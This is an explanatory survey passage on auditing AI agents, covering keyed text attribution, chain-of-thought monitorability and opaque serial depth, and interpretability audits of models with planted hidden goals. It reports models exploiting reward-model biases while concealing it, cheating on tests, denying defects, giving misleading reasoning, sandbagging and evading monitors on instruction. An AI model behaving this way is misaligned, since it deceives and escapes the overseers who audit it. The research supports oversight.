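Sometimes an auditor has only a text, because the log is gone or someone has copied the agents' work into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing for this situation, a method that hides a signal in each agent's choice of words. Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others less likely as it writes. An auditor with all the keys scores each stretch of text against every key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

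Two language models working from the text alone assigned at most 32% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 81.8% to 86.7% for this method. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from having any keyed signal.

Finding the agent responsible for a failure is much harder. The researchers tested three procedures in which a language model looks for that agent, using a different set of transcripts. When the transcripts included every agent's name, the procedures identified the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases. Without the names, they did so in at most 4.17%. When the researchers used the hidden signals to restore the names, accuracy rose to between 21.51% and 24.45%. An auditor who relied on this method would still blame the wrong agent more than three times out of four.

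The method works only if the operator builds it into the agents beforehand, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens the signal. It recovers the order of passages in the finished document, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. It also cannot repair a record that someone has tampered with, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents*. For the leaked email, it might show that the drafting agent wrote the sentence with the customer's name, but not which file the name came from or whether a policy check had blocked an earlier version. The researchers also don't address deliberate forgery, and someone who obtained an agent's key could presumably produce text that the auditor would attribute to that agent.

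## How much of the reasoning passes through text that can be logged

If the email agent's log is complete and unaltered, an auditor who has the weights can reconstruct the model's state, so the state is observable in the control-theory sense. But most auditors will read only the text, which may leave out much of the reasoning because the model also computes between written tokens.

### Different internal states behind the same text

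Liu and colleagues' proof that a model's text reveals its state assumes that only visible tokens pass from one step to the next. In the same 2024 paper, they used GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to test four types of model that break this assumption. For each type, they varied the hidden part, let the model write up to 100 tokens, and looked for the largest group of internal trajectories (sequences of internal states) that produced identical text.

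| What the reader cannot see | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed system prompt of one ordinary token | 35% | 20% |
| A fixed system prompt of numbers that match no token | 70% | 15% |
| How much a memory keeps of the model's last output | 80% | 30% |

The fourth type, whose memory averages all earlier outputs, was not observable either. In the test with ordinary tokens, about 35 of the 100 possible system prompts led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, so no reader could tell from the text which of the 35 had been used.

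When Liu and colleagues optimised the user's prompt to bring out differences between 1,000 possible system prompts, the largest group fell to about 1%. But a hidden prompt can be designed to go unnoticed. They made one that left the beginning of Llama 2's answer to a question unchanged and only later caused it to add a link.

An operator can solve the problem of an ordinary hidden prompt by logging the prompt. The memories are harder to deal with because they consist of numbers that a text log omits. Liu and colleagues also prove that a model can become unobservable if it feeds numbers back to itself instead of tokens. These results concern small, old models with improvised memories, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. They also measure how many internal states fit a text, but not how much reasoning could take place in those states.

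### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to measure how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out as text. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of steps, each depending on the one before, between two points that people can read. A language model does many calculations in parallel, but each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so one pass through the model allows only a limited chain of dependent steps. To reason for longer, an ordinary model has to write a token and read it back.

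For example, a tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a multiplication, an addition of two numbers, or a simple function of one number as one step. Steps that can run at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, since the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

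- First hidden layer: multiply (1), apply a function (1). Depth 2.
- Second hidden layer: multiply (1), add four numbers (2), apply a function (1). Depth 4.
- Output: multiply (1), add four numbers (2). Depth 3.

The total depth is 9. Suppose the second hidden layer feeds its output back into itself and runs ten times. This looped network has the same weights, but its depth is 2 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 45. One could instead run the original network ten times and have it output a readable result after each run.

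| Network | Longest chain of steps | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one run | 9 | 9 |
| Second layer looped ten times | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary, ten runs with a readable result after each | 90 | 9 |

The network that writes down its results can do the longest chain of reasoning, and a reader can still check it every nine steps. This makes a chain of thought useful to an auditor. There are also theoretical reasons to expect hard tasks to need long chains. If widely believed conjectures hold, very shallow circuits of a reasonable size cannot solve some problems that ordinary computers can, including a standard form of planning.

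The same method shows how depth grows in different designs. Below, L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations, T the number of tokens in the context, and C the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Chain of thought made of unreadable vectors | C × L × (log T + log D) |
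| Unreadable memory that persists between requests | No limit |

A longer context barely increases the depth of an ordinary transformer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T for Google's Gemma 3 27B, where T is the context length, so doubling the context adds only 20 to the depth. If a model reasons in unreadable vectors, doubling the number of reasoning steps doubles the depth.

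All these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest circuit that does the same job as a large network is usually impractical. They put a maximum on how much sequential reasoning could happen outside the text, but don't measure how much does. They also depend on which points someone counts as readable, and Google DeepMind's next comparison shows how much this choice can matter.

### A model that revises its text in passes

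Most language models write one token at a time, but Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 passes. Between passes, it carries forward the draft and a vector of numbers for each position. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google calculated the model's depth with and without the assumption that people can read what it carries forward.

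| Model | Bound calculated by hand | Bound calculated by program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between passes | | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between passes | | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma, which is based on Gemma 4 26B A4B, has 28.6 times that model's depth if nobody can read the intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if somebody can. The 28.6 figure assumes DiffusionGemma runs all 48 passes, though it normally stops after 12 to 16.

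Engels and colleagues tested which figure was more appropriate by replacing the information in each vector with a short list of likely tokens. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science when the list contained only tokens with a probability above 3%. Even after the first pass, more than 85% of the listed tokens were recognisable guesses at the final text, such as the word that would end up in or near that position. This is good evidence for the lower figure, although the remaining tokens could still carry information that a reader would miss.

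The finished text may not show how the model reasoned, even if each draft is readable. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The model wrote 9, worked through the reasoning, then changed the answer to 8. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs it wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. The finished text did not contain the 3, so an auditor would need the intermediate drafts to follow the calculation. An operator who wants a complete record of such a model's reasoning has to log every draft.

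### Deciding in advance what counts as readable

In November 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues), which offers a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. Its developers must not have added new symbols or vectors to that output, or changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Anyone who knows the model's design and training plan can apply the rule before training starts.

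For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a context of S tokens, their measure is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Take 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and a million tokens of context. The depth is 61 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,429. If the model ran through all its layers twice before writing a token, the depth would double to 10,858, about the same as for a model with 122 layers. If it reasoned for 1,000 steps in unreadable vectors, the depth would be more than five million. (Sheffield and colleagues allow different basic operations from Google DeepMind's, so their numbers and the Gemma bounds aren't directly comparable.)

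No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 on this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Summarising the context in text, keeping text memories or exchanging text with other agents doesn't increase depth. If an agent stored its memories as vectors, its depth would increase with every memory that built on an earlier one.

Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in the definition that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long but very small calculations. They also find the high figure for Kimi K3 somewhat concerning. They note that the measure does not reflect how later training changes the text, so a model's depth stays the same even if its chain of thought gradually turns into gibberish. For that reason, they recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of how informative the text is.

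### Faithful text and useful text

A model with low depth has to write something down during long reasoning, but an auditor also needs that text to be accurate and usable. Davies and Bearman describe chain-of-thought monitoring as a series of five links and suggest what developers could report about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and complex reasoning requires it | The model reasons in its activations instead | Raw text and design details, for qualified outsiders |
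| People can read it | The model drifts into private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation | The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Results from several faithfulness tests |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or a bad rationale misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses |
| It adds to what the actions show | The text is too thin to help | Detection rates with and without the text |

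A comparison of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026 found that none of the three had reported on all five links, though each link had been reported on by at least one developer.

People often confuse the third and fourth conditions. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour of interest. Suppose the refund agent writes that it is refusing a request because the photo is blurred, when the customer's name actually caused the refusal. This text is unfaithful, and a monitor looking for discrimination would find no sign of it there. But if the agent also writes that it will issue another refund without asking the manager, a monitor looking for missing approvals can catch that. Faithful text can also be useless to a monitor that doesn't understand the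 subject.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They may plant a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it. They can cut or alter part of the text to see whether the answer depends on that part. They can also reword the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information a reader couldn't see. Each test detects a different kind of failure, so Davies and Bearman recommend using several.

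None of these tests compares the text with a full account of the computation, because nobody has one for a large model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, made a more limited comparison between evidence from inside the model and the verdicts of a monitor and of human experts. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. When they altered a pattern in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random alterations. This is modest evidence that the reasoning step in the text corresponded to something that affected the answer.

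A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. They matched the human label in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers saw that the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the flaw didn't exist. Across three models, the jury identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but possible.

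In their other study, Li and colleagues planted hints in factual questions and attributed them to an authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but seven methods of analysing the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the change. A simple rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the chain of thought was faithful, or even that it had helped the monitor. The studies are small, and the jurors were not the strongest models available by late 2026. Auditors still have good reason not to treat a successful test of one property as evidence of the other.

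### What OpenAI's monitorability tests found

The most widely used tests of monitorability come from OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the company summarised in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The paper has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, and in each a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. Some evaluations change the input, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can tell which solution the model used. The rest concern a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on an impossible coding task.

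The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the other cases.

In almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than those given only actions and final outputs. They also did better when the model reasoned at greater length. Results varied by subject, and monitors did very badly on a test of whether a model was adjusting its moral judgements to please the user. Two large reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards, didn't noticeably reduce monitorability.

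OpenAI also trained a family of models, varying the computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100. A developer could often let a smaller model reason for longer, instead of running a large model with little reasoning, and get nearly the same performance with a more informative chain of thought. OpenAI calls the drawback of this choice a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

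Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, gave monitors more information. Most of this was in the chain of thought the model wrote before replying, not in the reply. This gives auditors a practical reason to keep the full context and a working copy of the model, since they need both to ask such questions after an incident.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI had a model with a less informative chain of thought. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. A looped transformer runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes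 a token, like the toy network above. This gets more performance out of a smaller model, but also lets it do more reasoning without writing anything down.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, had called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Its co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

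Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reports that several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. They argued that if a small amount of looping gave OpenAI an advantage, its competitors would have a reason to copy the method and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had used models' chains of thought to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's models that July.

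OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He added that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny in this reply that Astra uses recurrence.

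If the figure is right, Astra is nowhere near a model that reasons in vectors for thousands of steps. But Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Depth has grown so slowly that even doubling it would equal years of ordinary growth. Outsiders can't check any of this without details of the design.

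OpenAI has not settled the question since. Kahn treated recurrent depth as a fact, but Davies and Bearman, whose account runs through October 2026, say the company had not categorically confirmed it. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim to press reports.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used the tests from 2025 and gave the monitor different parts of the record. Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the chain of thought alone at most lengths, and generally harder from the full record too. With actions alone, monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI attributes some of that difference to faults in the tests.

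Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed for longer ones, but it remained in a few tests. For example, when a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answer to a health question, the chain of thought tended to give a reason that looked independent of that opinion. An operator who logs everything Astra writes may therefore find little or no reasoning for some actions and misleading reasoning for others.

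Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks such a model can complete this way may now be about ten times longer. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a version with reasoning turned off, but the result weakens the argument that a model has to reason in text to do anything complicated.

Astra could also control its own chain of thought better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lower-case letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When told to think about anything except the history question it had been asked, Astra described a mug and sunlight on a desk in its chain of thought, then answered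 correctly. That question required only recall, which a model can do in a single pass.

Auditors have a reason to prefer a model that is bad at shaping its reasoning on request, because it probably can't disguise that reasoning either. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text.

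OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase in control, which is consistent with Pachocki's reply. The increase came mainly during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why. OpenAI's statement covers only control, so greater depth may still have contributed to the shorter chains or to the wider range of tasks that Astra can do without them. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think the public evidence is consistent with a significant contribution from the architecture.

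The company released Astra anyway, mainly because the model broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in most of its tests. It also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought. One candidate is reading the activations directly.

### Gemini and Claude

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's competitors have disclosed smaller changes in the same direction. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", but said that its chain of thought was still legible and informative and that the model didn't obscure it spontaneously. At equal lengths, Argon controlled its chain of thought no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

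Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class, reporting that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt. Anthropic also consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits of Claude models, though less in the more powerful ones.

The three companies use different tests and definitions, so nobody can tell from these disclosures which model is easiest to monitor. They also ran most of the tests themselves on private data. An operator choosing a model for an agent that must be auditable has little evidence to use beyond each company's comparison with its own earlier models.

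### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the text less informative without removing the behaviour. Some recent evidence suggests that training can also repair such damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing reasoning that makes its output more predictable. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a pair is

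log (probability of the output given its own chain) − log (average probability of that output over all the chains),

divided by the length of the output.

Suppose the refund agent writes four chains of thought about one request, and the probability that it then outputs the single token "refuse" is 0.9 after two of them and 0.1 after the other two. The average is 0.5. If the agent refuses after one of the first two chains, the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.9 / 0.5, or about 0.59. If all four chains contain only vague remarks and the probability is 0.5 after each, the reward is zero. The method doesn't use a monitor, so there is none for the model to learn to evade. Limiting how much the output after a given chain may change discourages the model from inventing a private code.

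Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning earlier training had made less informative:

- They had trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. On a set of difficult science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%.
- A small coding model had learned to cheat on tests without mentioning it. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.
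- A customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining ones, up from 39.5%.

Longer text doesn't explain most of these gains. When the researchers rewarded the coding model for length, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. Some of the improvement came from the coding model cheating much less often (26.6% of the time instead of 86.3%). That drop is welcome, but it means the method changes a model's behaviour as well as revealing it.

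The researchers created these problems deliberately in open-weight models, and they haven't shown that the gains survive further training or attempts at evasion. Even in the coding test, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating. The method also rewards text that predicts the output, which is weaker than requiring the text to contain all the reasoning behind that output. A model that can do a task in a single pass could learn to state its decision clearly without explaining why it made it.

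## What auditors learn from access to a model's internals

If a model's written reasoning doesn't explain why it refused a refund, an auditor who has the weights can look for the reason in the activations. To test how well this works, researchers train a model to have a secret and count how often auditors discover it. Tools that read activations have helped in some of these tests, but searching the training data or prompting the model in many ways has usually helped more.

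### How the main tools work

Suppose a model that decides refund requests is so small that its activations at one layer are two numbers. They are close to (3, 1) when the model refuses a request and close to (1, 3) when it pays.

A probe is a simple formula researchers fit to labelled examples to predict a fact from the activations. Here it could subtract the second number from the first and predict a refusal if the result is positive. Probes take little compute to run, but the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses.

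A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and approximates each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the features, and nearly all of the f's are zero. Researchers name each feature after the texts in which it is most active, so one might be labeled "new customer". The autoencoder can miss a concept that was rare in its training text.

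Interventions change activations instead of reading them. In activation patching, an auditor could rerun a refused request, replace the activations (3, 1) with (1, 3) from a paid request, and see whether the model now pays. Steering adds a fixed direction, such as (−2, 2), to the activations, which has the same effect here. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, which takes less computation than trying every change.

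The newest tools translate activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the user is a new customer. A natural language autoencoder writes a description without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, and the researchers measure the result as

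1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is lost on the way through the text. Nothing in the training directly rewards true statements, and the descriptions often contain invented details. They are also long, at about 500 tokens per activation. Describing a single layer of the email agent's 40,000-token run would take about 20 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a run to read.

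### A model with a hidden motive

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on documents about an invented research paper that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden motive was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

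*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned, and three found the motive. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. In a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one that had never processed the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the auditors search for incriminating documents.

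In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with tools trained only on general text. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% with only other tools. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations behind the answer into text, and found a mention of known reward model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

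This is good evidence that activations can reveal something the model conceals, although the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the invented paper, and it may have drawn on that as well as on the activations. The result also depended on which layer the auditor read. An autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never the reward model.

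Auditors who could search only the early training data often typed in "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately, without any internal tool. The autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Auditors with all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and looked there, but the autoencoder did help them.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

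Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for testing auditing tools, because one model is too small a basis for judging a tool. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All had further training not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses about the behaviour per attempt.

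| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and 50 transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and many answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |

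The last three methods use only the model's output. In each, a helper model writes a wide variety of prompts, which the investigator rarely did well on its own.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession. The best output-based methods did better even on the models where internal tools helped most.

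Some gains were much larger than the averages suggest. Using chat alone, the investigator exposed one group's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. Sparse features related to AI governance led it to ask about specific laws, and it then succeeded eight times. It succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle and 15 times with the helper-written opening words. In other cases the investigator had good evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The sparse features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

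These results probably understate what internal tools can do, because a stronger investigator might make better use of the same evidence. But the planted behaviours may bias the comparison in those tools' favour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that arose gradually could be spread more widely.

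Whether auditors find a behaviour also depends on how readily the model talks about it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted clinical biases. An auditor without internal tools found the bias more often in models that put it into words more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), a team of human auditors with access to activations correctly classified only one of five models, some of which were hiding their abilities.

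### Models that misdescribe their own rules

A tool that reads a model's internals can appear to work when the auditor could have got the same answer by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Each rule used one to four of ten fields, such as a car's colour or a film's release year. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third were not trained to explain it. An AI auditor received ten examples of a model's answers and had to predict its answers to new questions.

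| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When a model's answers were truthful, questioning it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the answers were deceptive or explained nothing useful, gradient methods improved predictions by about three to five points. Sparse features and circuit tracing, which maps the steps from one feature to the next, gave no reliable benefit.

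Zhong and colleagues also found that the scores from relevance patching depended mostly on whether a field was part of the rule, while most of the other tools' scores depended more on which field it was, whether or not the model used it. The logged risk score that had no effect on refunds presents the same difficulty. Gradient methods do better because they measure how the output responds to a change.

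The gains were modest even under favourable conditions, with models of only two billion parameters, named fields and short rules. When the rule used four fields, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the tools and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Auditors of real agents usually have to explain behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected such behaviour and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of results of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b, the model made the error in only one of 30. It had been relying on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

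The researchers then tested whether tools for reading the model's internals helped an AI predictor guess the results of such edits. The predictor read the conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour, with or without access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse features. None of the three improved its predictions. This held for predictors from three companies, and it still held after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

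Their explanation is that a planted secret stands out. Researchers often test these tools on models that have learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, so a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation is a strong clue. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which Karvonen also co-wrote, reports that oracles matched or beat the best output-based methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks. The cause of a natural error, by contrast, is usually already in the conversation, as the names max and min were. The tools' output nearly always included both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly connected them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

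Karvonen and colleagues did not let the predictor intervene on the model, since that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Auditors can intervene, and a full investigation by editing prompts cost only one or two dollars. Tools that use a model's internals are most needed when editing prompts can't give a clear answer, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The negative result is discouraging for those cases, but it doesn't settle whether the tools would help.

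Asking a model about its behaviour is no substitute for examining its internals. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes equally well, so the experiment gave no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its behaviour.

### Reading an activation or guessing from the text

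*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that a tool for describing a model's internal states can do more than reconstruct the nearby text and add a plausible guess. The tool gave three different descriptions for three versions of one model, each hiding a different word. All three versions processed exactly the same text, so the text alone can't account for the difference.

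Reliability still varies widely between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an activation oracle on lies told by eight models that were hiding a goal. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of honest answers, the oracle caught 6% of the lies from one model and between 13% and 99% from the others. It was trained on the original model's activations, not those of the altered versions, which may explain some of the misses. An auditor wouldn't know which of these rates to expect from a new model.

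*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests reading the most confident answers first. For the oracles it tested, a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one in more than 66% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. That is enough to rank leads usefully but too weak to support a finding. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that performance on every auditing task improved early in training, but that longer training could worsen performance on some of them. They also extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims. Together, these changes improved the results.

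### One network with thousands of explanations

Better tools may not be enough, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Suppose the shop flags a parcel when the courier and the customer disagree about whether it arrived. This function is called XOR, and it outputs "yes" if exactly one of its two inputs is "yes". One way to compute it is to check that at least one party says yes and that they don't both say yes. Another is to check for "courier yes, customer no" and for the reverse, and flag the parcel if either is true.

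A researcher who wants to know which method a network uses has to interpret its neurons. Imagine one with these values:

| Courier | Customer | Neuron | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 | "On" above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Off | Off | Off |
| Yes | No | 1 | On | Off | Off |
| No | Yes | 2 | On | On | Off |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | On | On | On |

A researcher can read the neuron as "at least one says yes", "the customer says yes" or "both say yes", depending on the threshold they choose for counting it as active. All three readings fit every case.

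Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 altogether. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for each one by changing the network's neurons. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

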